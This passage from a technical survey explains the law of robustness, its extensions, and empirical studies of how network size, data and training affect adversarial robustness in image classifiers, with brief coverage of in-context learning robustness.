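A network with continuous weights can compute infinitely many functions. But if we round each of its $p$ weights to one of $K$ values, only $N = K^p$ functions remain, and rounding finely enough hardly changes any of them. So $\log N = p \log K$, which is $p$ up to a logarithmic factor.

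For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into a predictable part $g(x_i)$ and noise $z_i$. They show that, except with small probability over the data, a model's training error can fall $\tau$ below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise, so that $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x_i) z_i \ge \tau/4$. A smooth function is nearly constant, so its outputs can barely correlate with noise that changes from one example to the next.

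The proof uses the number of parameters only to count the functions that a model can compute, so extra size helps by making more functions available. Exact copies of a unit don't help, because merging them gives a narrower network that computes the same function, and the narrower network's stricter bound then applies. Bubeck and Sellke make a similar point about distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The small network's bound improves by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one.

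Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost always more than 1 apart, so one can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training point and let it fall to zero within a distance of 1. This function fits every label, has a bounded Lipschitz constant and needs only $n(d+1)$ stored numbers. But a new random point is also almost always more than 1 away from every training point, so the function outputs zero there regardless of the correct label.

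### Predictions for digits and photographs

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They stressed that the comparison was highly speculative. Under adversarial training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The law predicts that a robust network needs between 1 and 10 million parameters, while the classical rule would predict tens of thousands.

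The two ranges overlap only between 1 and 3 million, but the law comes closer than the classical rule. It predicts a wide range because nobody knows which value of $d$ to use. Many pixels in the digit images are always blank and neighbouring pixels are similar, so the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke used effective dimensions between 15 and 150. Published estimates of MNIST's dimension are slightly above 10, but a distribution confined to a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions.

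Bubeck and Sellke predicted that good robust models for ImageNet need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training robustly on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion, which they suggested might be too few. The prediction is very sensitive to the number of images and their effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke used the full collection of about 14 million images and an effective dimension of roughly 2,000, although one study they cite estimates about 40. Many experiments use only the 1,000-class version, which has about 1.2 million training images.

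| Images | Effective dimension | Predicted parameters ($nd$) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| 1.2 million | 2,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 1.2 million | 40 | 48 million |

If the lowest values are right, the networks of 2021 were already large enough. We therefore can't use the law to determine whether they were too small, and results from larger adversarially trained ImageNet models are better evidence.

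The law is also hard to apply to MNIST because it assumes noisy labels, and most digits have one clear label, so $\sigma^2$ in the strict sense is close to zero. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively replace it with the error of a reasonably good ordinary model, a couple of percent on MNIST. That error measures how hard the problem is rather than randomness in the labels. They expect some version of the law to hold without noise, but proving it would require studying how training algorithms behave as well as which functions a network can compute.

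The law and the experiments also use different quantities. The law measures a perturbation by its total length, whereas Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel. The law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under attack. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a network with few errors under attack has a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant. But the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all inputs, so a network could be robust on almost every test image and still have a huge constant because of one steep region far from all of them.

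### Ways around the law

The law covers only models whose training error is below the noise level. A model can be smaller and still smooth if training stops once the error reaches that level. Bubeck and Sellke note that experiments by Rice and colleagues in 2020 had already confirmed that stopping early helps.

A small average gradient is a weaker requirement than a small maximum, and it doesn't guarantee robustness. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit noisy data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Such a model can still be perfectly flat at an input and steep a short distance away, where an attacker can easily reach.

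von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use a measure that accounts for this. They call it class stability, and it is the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. It also suits classifiers better than the Lipschitz constant does. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes its Lipschitz constant ten times as large without changing a single answer, but class stability stays the same.

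For a family of $N$ classifiers, they prove under isoperimetry and some mild conditions that a classifier whose training error is at least $\tau$ below the lowest error in the family on new data has class stability $S$ of at most about

$$S \lesssim \frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{nd}}$$

when $d$ is large. A network with 16-bit weights can be in at most $2^{16p}$ states, so $\log N$ is at most about $11p$. High stability therefore again needs a number of parameters on the order of $nd$, even though the measure is an average. For networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar result only for a different measure, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which brings the maximum back in.

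They also trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. Class stability increased with width and then levelled off, including in networks with step-like activations that have no finite Lipschitz constant. They suggest it levelled off because even the best possible classifier has a finite distance to its boundaries. The increase agrees with the direction of the law but doesn't test the predicted size of $nd$. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks also classified only about 50% of test images correctly, so their behaviour may not carry over to accurate classifiers. They estimated distances by attacking the networks, so a better attack could find shorter distances.

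### Data without isoperimetry

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop this condition and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their bound is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \tau\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}},$$

which lacks the factor $\sqrt{d}$. It holds for any standard way of measuring a perturbation, including the largest change to a single pixel. Wu and colleagues conclude that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on some data. They note that researchers had fitted CIFAR-10 robustly with about 1 million parameters, far fewer than the 154 million that the original law gives if every pixel value counts as a dimension.

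The weaker lower bound has to hold for every bounded distribution, including easy ones, so it can rule out fewer networks. That doesn't prove that smaller networks can fit data smoothly, and the original bound still applies wherever isoperimetry holds.

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound that no model can escape, however large:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \tau\, n^{1/d}.$$

If enough points lie in a bounded region, some must be close together. Noise gives some of these neighbours different labels, and a function that fits both must be steep between them. This effect scales with $n^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of points and $d$ is their dimension, so it is small in high dimensions. For 60,000 images, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.01 when $d$ is 784 and 3.0 when $d$ is 10.

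The bounds suggest that when a dataset is very large for its dimension, using less of it may improve robustness. This seems to conflict with results on RobustBench, where extra synthetic images have brought large gains. The conflict arises because the bounds count each new example only as another noisy label to memorise, and don't account for what the model learns from it about new inputs.

Other work has relaxed further assumptions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models with several outputs and to training examples that are not independent, among other cases. According to the survey in *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to a broad family of losses, including those common in classification. These extensions make it less likely that the law is just a product of its assumptions, but all of them still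 give lower bounds.

### When enough parameters are not enough

A lower bound says how steep a model must be at least, so it places no limit on how steep a large one can be. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, asked when a network that is large enough for the law is actually robust. They measured the sensitivity of a trained model at a new input $z$:

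$$S(z) = \|z\|\,\|\nabla f(z)\|.$$

To first order, a perturbation 1% as long as the input can change the output by at most $0.01\,S(z)$. A model counts as robust if the sensitivity $S(z)$ stays bounded as the data grow. This condition is weaker than a small Lipschitz constant because it concerns typical inputs rather than the worst case.

They first studied random-features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the second. For common activations such as tanh, the sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, however many neurons the model has. The number of neurons cancels out in the proof because the term that describes how a new input interacts with the training data grows in proportion to it, and the solution divides that term by another that grows just as fast. The proof requires the input dimension to be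 large compared with $n^{2/3}$.

The second model was the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a two-layer network whose weights move only slightly from their starting values. With an even activation (one that gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$), the sensitivity is at most about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. This matches the law's lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so somewhat more than $nd$ parameters are enough to fit the data smoothly.

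Their experiments suggest that the activation matters a great deal. In tangent-kernel models on artificial data, the sensitivity kept falling with size when the activation was $x^2$, but with tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times as high. The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The positive result requires an even activation, which ReLU and tanh are not, so it doesn't cover most practical networks. Unlike practical networks, these models also don't learn new features. The experiments do show that meeting the law's size requirement can be enough for one design but not for another.

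Robust accuracy on new inputs may require far more parameters than robustly fitting the training data. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that about $nd$ parameters are enough for a ReLU network to classify $n$ well-separated $d$-dimensional training examples correctly under every allowed perturbation. But for some data, the number needed for high robust accuracy on new inputs grows exponentially with $d$, even when a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly.

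The proof starts with a grid of points on a hyperplane and moves each point slightly to one side or the other, which determines its class. A classifier that need not be robust can use the hyperplane to separate the classes. A robust classifier must also classify nearby inputs correctly, including the original grid point, so it has to store an arbitrary choice for every point. With $d = 10$ and ten grid positions along each of the hyperplane's nine dimensions, there are $10^9$ such choices. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, but the number of points that a network can label in every possible way grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the number of parameters must also grow exponentially with $d$.

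Li and colleagues conjecture that this explains why adversarially trained networks resist attacks on training images much better than attacks on new ones. If the data have only $k$ effective dimensions, the required network size is roughly exponential in $k$ instead of $d$, which is much smaller but could still be impractical. However, the theorem describes a worst case. The classes of neighboring grid points in the hard dataset follow no pattern, while the classes of real photographs follow patterns that a network can learn. The theorem shows that well-separated classes do not guarantee that a network of moderate size can be robust, but it does not show that photographs are as hard as the grid.

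### Two models in which size helps

Two recent analyses of simplified models conclude more directly that size helps.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, in which a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Their model has a single layer of simplified, linear attention and learns to predict a number from $d$ inputs. The adversary changes the distribution of tasks by up to a distance $\rho$. If $m$ is the dimension of each attention head and $n$ is now the number of examples in the prompt, the expected error satisfies

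$$R(\rho) \le R(0) + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Zhang and colleagues infer that the largest tolerable change grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so a head must be four times as large to tolerate twice the change. But the $\rho^2$ term doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, so for a fixed number of examples the guarantee must eventually stop improving.

A more serious problem is that the theorem largely assumes larger heads make the model less sensitive. The paper shows that the trained model performs ridge regression, a standard statistical method, but the formula for its sensitivity doesn't contain $m$. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ enters later as a scaling assumption. The team checked its derivations in the proof-checking language Lean, but this can only confirm what follows from the assumptions.

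They also tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters by reversing the labels of some examples in the prompt. The table shows the largest share of reversed labels at which models in the Qwen2.5-Instruct family kept at least 70% accuracy in classifying content as safe or unsafe.

| Parameters | Head dimension | Layers | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
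| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

With eight examples, the largest model did little better than the smallest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3-billion-parameter model's lead to its extra layers, but in another family a 24-layer model tolerated fewer reversed labels than a 12-layer one with the same head dimension. A model that stays 70% accurate when most of the labels are wrong probably relies on what it learned about the task in earlier training, which is different from learning robustly from the prompt. Reversing labels is also a crude attack, since nobody searched for the prompt that would most reduce a particular model's accuracy.

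The other analysis concerns Hopfield networks, simple models of memory in which each unit is either +1 or −1. The network changes its units to lower an energy function until it settles in a local minimum. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* compares this to a ball rolling into a valley. *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) analyses a version whose energy depends on products of $k$ units at a time. A "teacher" network produces many noisy examples of one hidden pattern, and a "student" network stores the examples and tries to recover the pattern.

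The attacker starts with the hidden pattern and replaces a share $a$ of its entries with those of one stored example. The student then either returns to the pattern or settles on the example. All the stored examples together pull it towards the pattern with a strength proportional to $\eta\alpha(1-a)^{k-1}$, where $\alpha$ is proportional to the number of examples and $\eta$ depends on how noisy they are. The attacker's example pulls the other way with a strength proportional to $a^{k-1}$. The two are equal when

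$$a^* = \frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(k-1)}}{1 + (\eta\alpha)^{1/(k-1)}},$$

and the student recovers the pattern if $a$ is smaller than this. With $k = 4$ and $\eta = 1$, the attacker must replace half of the entries when $\alpha = 1$, two-thirds when $\alpha = 8$ and three-quarters when $\alpha = 27$. Simulations with 1,024 units agreed well with the formula for a typical example.

This is close to the original redundancy argument, because many stored examples support the same answer and the attacker uses only one. Thériault and Tantari suggest that the same mechanism protects larger networks, but it would do so only if attacks exploit just a few weights. An attacker who knows a real network's weights can use its gradient to exploit many of them at once.

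"Size" here also means the number of stored examples, which play the role of a network's weights in the analogy. More examples make the student more robust because they are all noisy versions of the same pattern and their errors tend to cancel. In the law of robustness, by contrast, more examples make a smooth fit harder because the model memorises part of the noise in each label. Real classifiers learn shared patterns and can also memorise individual labels. The teacher has only one pattern, so the model has no second class for an attacker to aim at, and Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that a fuller account of misclassification would need at least two patterns.

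## Image classifiers: how far size raises robust accuracy

The theory does not establish how much more robust larger networks are in practice. The most careful measurements come from image classifiers, because researchers have trained hundreds of them at several sizes and tested them with strong attacks at fixed perturbation limits. Nearly all of these networks were trained adversarially, so the results mostly show how much size adds to a defence that already partly works.

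### Early results with wider and deeper networks

After their tests on handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used a network for CIFAR-10 that was ten times as wide as the standard design. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that the extra width improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Later teams also reported their best results with wide networks.

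In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) varied depth instead. They trained ResNets on ImageNet using only attacked images, in which each colour value could change by up to 16 out of 255. The test attack took 2,000 small steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Layers | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
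| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of ordinary accuracy under ordinary training. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training. The gains in robust accuracy were steady but small, at 4.5 points for about four times as many layers. The scores aren't comparable with those on RobustBench, because the attacker here had to reach one particular class out of 1,000, which is harder than causing any wrong answer.

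Changes to the training method had much larger effects. A 152-layer network trained on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked images had a robust accuracy of 20.9%, while training on attacked images alone raised it to 39.2%. Xie and Yuille traced the difference to batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using their mean and variance across a batch of images. Attacked and unaltered images have different means and variances, so values computed from a mixed batch fit neither kind well. Using separate values for each kind raised the robust accuracy of the network trained on the mixture to 38.3%, a gain almost four times as large as that from quadrupling the depth.

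Against a 10-step attack, the network trained on the mixture scored 56.2%, compared with 52.5% for the one trained only on attacked images. By 100 steps, the network trained only on attacked images scored higher, so the weaker test alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### What extra width improves

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies the original correctly and gives the same answer for every allowed alteration. Wu and colleagues measured these conditions separately. They define perturbation stability as the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is right.

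The balance between the two depends on a setting, $\lambda$, in the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in S}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

The first term penalises ordinary errors, and the second penalises how much an attack can raise the loss. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. The team also used TRADES, a popular variant whose second term measures how far an attack changes the network's output.

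They trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at one, five and ten times the base width and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255, the usual limit. These are their results for TRADES, first with the standard $\lambda$ of 6 and then with the best $\lambda$ for each width.

| Width | $\lambda$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
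| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

Earlier researchers chose $\lambda = 6$ on a small network and reused it for wide ones. With that setting, stability fell as width grew, and the widest network was no more robust than the one half as wide. Wider networks needed a larger $\lambda$, so comparisons that keep it fixed understate the benefit of width. Even with the best settings, going from width 5 to width 10 roughly quadrupled the number of weights but added only 0.8 points of robust accuracy.

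Wu and colleagues' figures suggest a milder reading than their conclusion that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation. Stability minus robust accuracy is the share of images to which a network gives the same wrong answer before and after an attack. At $\lambda = 6$ this share was 21.5% for the narrowest network and 13.1% for the widest, which accounts for all of the narrowest network's higher stability. Among images that the networks classified correctly before the attack, the attack succeeded on 37% for the narrowest network and 36% for the widest. With the best settings, these rates were 35% and 31%, and about two-thirds of the proportional gain in robust accuracy came from better ordinary accuracy, with the rest coming from better resistance to attacks.

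The results for the original form of adversarial training support their concern more clearly. At $\lambda = 1$, the attack success rate rose from 38% in the narrowest network to 41% in the widest.

The team also offers a theoretical explanation. They prove that, for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most on the order of $\sqrt{mH}$, where $m$ is the width and $H$ the depth. This upper bound allows wider networks to be steeper but doesn't show that they are. The networks they measured during training did become steeper with width. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which sets no limit on how steep a large network can be.

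### Compute as a substitute for better methods

By 2023 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen to 71%, from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Industrial laboratories with big computing budgets had trained many of the top networks, which were often very large. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how much higher robust accuracy could go with more computing power.

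They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of four network sizes (36 to 266 million parameters), two activation functions, two losses, five numbers of attack steps, two training schedules, and the presence or absence of a million synthetic images. They divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the most robust model in each and fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times \text{compute}^{\,0.01}.$$

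Using ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.023$, which raises 70% to about 71.6%. Going from 71% to 90% takes $(90/71)^{100} \approx 2 \times 10^{10}$ times as much compute.

That last number is very uncertain, partly because the published exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce the requirement to about 7 million times as much compute, and 0.005 would raise it to about $4 \times 10^{20}$ times. The data also cover only a hundredfold range of compute, and the formula has no ceiling, so it eventually predicts accuracies above 100%. The formula is better evidence that extra compute raised robust accuracy only slightly within the range tested than it is of how much compute a higher accuracy would require.

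Compute also differs from size, because much of the extra compute in these runs went to more attack steps or more passes through the same images. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from the training choices, the most important predictors were synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters. Results varied widely with the loss and with whether training averaged the weights over time in runs without synthetic images, but those choices mattered less and size mattered more in runs with them.

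Their best model reached a robust accuracy of only 60.1%, well below the record at the time. When they followed a published recipe that had produced 63.6%, they got 59.9%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. They suspect that such methods depend on small details of the training setup. Their curve therefore describes somewhat weaker training than the best teams had achieved.

### Separating size from data

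Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied model size and data separately. They trained eight networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, using almost every image only once. The images came from seven generators, whose quality they measured with FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic images with those of real ones. A perfect match has an FID of zero, and the generators ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65.

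With $N$ parameters and $D$ images, the loss on test images followed

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E,$$

where $B = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}$ and $E = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. The team converted the loss into robust accuracy with a second fit, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$.

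These formulas make it possible to change one factor at a time. The table starts from 100 million images from the best generator and the largest network in the fit, which has 316 million parameters.

| Change | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0% |
| Ten times the parameters | 72.9% |
| Ten times the images | 74.3% |
| Ten times both | 76.3% |
| Unlimited parameters | 75.5% |
| Unlimited images | 79.1% |
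| Unlimited parameters and images | 83.7% |
| Unlimited parameters and perfect images | 89.8% |

At this scale, even an infinitely large network would gain only about 4.5 points unless the training data also improved, so size is not the main constraint. The formula doesn't apply to small networks trained on a lot of good data. Those did worse than it predicts, apparently because they ran out of capacity, and Bartoldson and colleagues left them out of the fit.

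The team used the law to decide how to allocate a fixed amount of compute. Under the law, parameters and images should increase at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. By that standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. Its robust accuracy was 70.69% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard test. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many, reached 71.59% when trained on more images with the same compute.

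Their largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on a mix of real images and 500 million synthetic ones, some of them repeats. It topped the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The formula predicts about 73.6% for these settings, although it was fitted only to smaller runs. That prediction is for a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack, which the leaderboard uses. Scores under the weaker attack are usually about one point higher, so the formula slightly underestimated the network's accuracy.

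Further gains would require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with perfect synthetic data, whereas training the record network took a little over $10^{21}$. Running $10^{30}$ operations would take 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years. According to the formula, the most efficient use of that computation would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on roughly 45 trillion images, and its robust accuracy would still be about a percentage point below the plateau.

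The plateau is an extrapolation. A second version of the law, which models the effect of poor images differently, gives $E = 0.52$ for perfect images instead of 0.48. With the same conversion to accuracy, that lowers the plateau from about 90% to 87%.

### Why the two forecasts differ

If researchers divide the compute well between parameters and images, using ten times as much raises robust accuracy from 71% to about 72.6% by the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, and to about 74% by that of Bartoldson and colleagues.

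The main reason is probably the supply of data. In the 320-model study, no network was trained on more than a million synthetic images, so runs with more compute often repeated the same images. In the later study, extra compute went into either a larger network or new images. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that robust accuracy rose faster with compute when they added synthetic images.

The formulas also differ in whether they limit accuracy. The first is a power law in accuracy with no ceiling, so enough compute would reach any score, whereas the second is a loss with a fixed remainder, which implies that some scores are out of reach. The first forecast therefore has slower progress over the next few points but higher accuracy in the distant future. The two forecasts roughly match on the compute needed to get from the low seventies to about 90%, which is at least a billion times as much.

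### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence that a plateau near 90% might occur because some test images no longer match their labels. The plateau might also mean that the formula is wrong or that current training methods have a limit.

They took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, some of which it may have misclassified even before the attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals. The people averaged about 64% on the attacked versions, about 25 points lower than on the originals. If the people and GPT-4 would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images perfectly, their overall scores would be 90.46% and 85.31%, respectively.

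The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, as when an attack turned a horse into something that looked like a dog. In the rest, people could not make out any clear object.

The 8/255 limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same, but it evidently did not for these 727 images. Without them, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimated human score is 96.46%. The gap is still about 17 points, but the highest score one could reasonably expect is much closer to 100%.

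The human figure doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person. Three researchers from one laboratory are also a small sample. The close match between their 90.46% and the formula's plateau of 89.8% may be partly luck, especially since the other version of the law gives a lower plateau.

The share of invalid images may also rise as networks become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A more robust network has fewer meaningless patterns for an attacker to exploit, so a successful attack has to change what the picture shows. If the share does rise, the benchmark becomes less reliable as scores approach the human level.

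### Capacity or training data?

A network might do badly under attack because it is too small to fit the training images robustly, or because what it learns from them doesn't carry over to new images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found strong evidence for the second explanation.

They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In such a network, if the score for the correct class exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$, no perturbation of total length $\epsilon$ can change the answer. The share of test images that meet this condition is the certified robust accuracy. Unlike a score based on attacks, it can only understate true robustness. They usually limited perturbations to a total length of 36/255, or about 0.14. This restricts the attacker much more than the usual threat model, in which changing all 3,072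 values by 8 steps gives a length of about 1.7.

The team trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and made more passes through the smaller ones so that every run used the same compute. Doubling the number of images added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Extra compute with the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

These networks could also fit the whole training set robustly. One had almost perfect certified accuracy on training images even for perturbations of length 1, but all did far worse on new images. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck. They expect larger networks to become useful when training sets are a few orders of magnitude larger, which fits Bartoldson and colleagues' recommendation to increase network size and training data together.

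#### Why robust learning needs more examples

Prach and Lampert also prove that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an accurate one. Suppose each input consists of 22 large numbers, each +1 or −1, and one tiny number. The label is an arbitrary function of the large numbers, and the sign of the tiny number always equals the label. An ordinary classifier can be perfectly accurate using only the sign of the tiny number.

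An attacker can set the tiny number to zero, so a robust classifier must compute the arbitrary function. That function has $2^{22}$ cases, or about 4.2 million. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can do no better than chance on the rest. The construction resembles the grid that Li and colleagues used to show that robust classifiers can need enormous networks, but here the shortage of training examples limits robustness before network size does.

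Real photographs resemble this example, though they are far less extreme. The team removed the 512 directions along which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified about 85% of test images correctly. These low-variance directions are examples of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. A small perturbation can overwrite them, so a robust network has to learn from other features, which seem to need more examples.

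### Larger images and more classes

Model size might matter more on a harder task than CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures and only ten classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack scores for 21 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, all tested on the same 1,000 images at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Several of the classifiers belong to families of networks that one team published with the same design but different sizes.

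| Family | Parameters, smallest | Robust accuracy | Parameters, largest | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 28.6 million | 50.1% | 198.1 million | 60.5% |
| ViT | 22.8 million | 49.5% | 87.1 million | 56.0% |
| XCiT | 26.3 million | 43.1% | 103.8 million | 49.6% |
| Swin, team A | 87.8 million | 57.7% | 196.8 million | 61.4% |
| Swin, team B | 87.8 million | 53.1% | 196.5 million | 55.5% |

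The larger network was more robust in every family, gaining the equivalent of about 7 to 12 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. The largest ConvNeXt scored 10.4 points higher than the smallest. For the same increase in size, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of only about 3 points on CIFAR-10. The difference is probably because the harder task benefits more from a large network's capacity, although the training methods also differ.

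Between the smallest and largest ConvNeXt, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73.4% to 78.1%, while the attack success rate fell from 32% to 23%. About two-thirds of the proportional gain in robust accuracy therefore came from better resistance to attacks, the reverse of the pattern in the CIFAR-10 networks of Wu and colleagues. With 1,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little.

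Networks of equal size can differ by more than this. Three Swin networks with 87.8 million parameters, each from a different team, scored 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%. Better methods sometimes made up for a large difference in size: the smallest ViT, with 22.8 million parameters, matched an XCiT with 103.8 million, more than four times as many. The teams differed in pretraining, in how they varied the training images and in other ways, so the table can't show which choice was responsible.

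The highest score in the tables is 62.3%, from a Swin network with 196.5 million parameters. The network has far fewer than the 10 to 100 billion parameters that Bubeck and Sellke predicted for good robust ImageNet models, but its score could still be much higher.

#### Robust networks and human judgement

Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust networks classify images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two proposed classes, with ten judging each picture.

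Classifiers agreed with individual people 49% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, on pictures made to expose their own weaknesses. The majority answer of the other participants predicted the same people's answers 85% to 87% of the time. The other 17 classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

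Across those 17 networks, neither the number of parameters nor robust accuracy correlated significantly with agreement with people, though a sample this small could miss a correlation. The pictures also differ from real photographs by more than the small changes used in adversarial training, so these disagreements are not failures under the threat model. Still, they suggest that a network can gain robust accuracy without its categories becoming much more like people's.

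### Size without adversarial training

The largest reported benefit of size comes from networks that mostly had no adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports results for 36 models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times the parameters went with a drop of about 13 points in attack success rate, while ten times the training images went with a drop of only 3.2 points.

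Larger models tend to have larger training sets, so these figures partly count the same effect twice. When the researchers fitted both factors together, ten times the parameters added 12.5 points and ten times the images added only 0.5.

This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 results, in which data mattered more than size, but the two sets of results involved different kinds of attack and different extra data. None of the attacks on the 36 models used a model's gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues added images of known quality from the same ten classes, while the largest training sets for the 36 models consisted of images and captions from the web. The most robust of the 36 models, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time on average. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were slightly less robust.

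Training on the attack could again make up for a lack of size. An ordinary ResNet-50, one of the smallest models, did badly even when the researchers laid only faint geometric masks over the images. After they fine-tuned it for three passes through ImageNet with masks on half the images, its accuracy on masked images came close to that of people. The improvement carried over to masks with new shapes and angles, but not to masks in new colours.

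## Language models: size, adversarial training and attack compute

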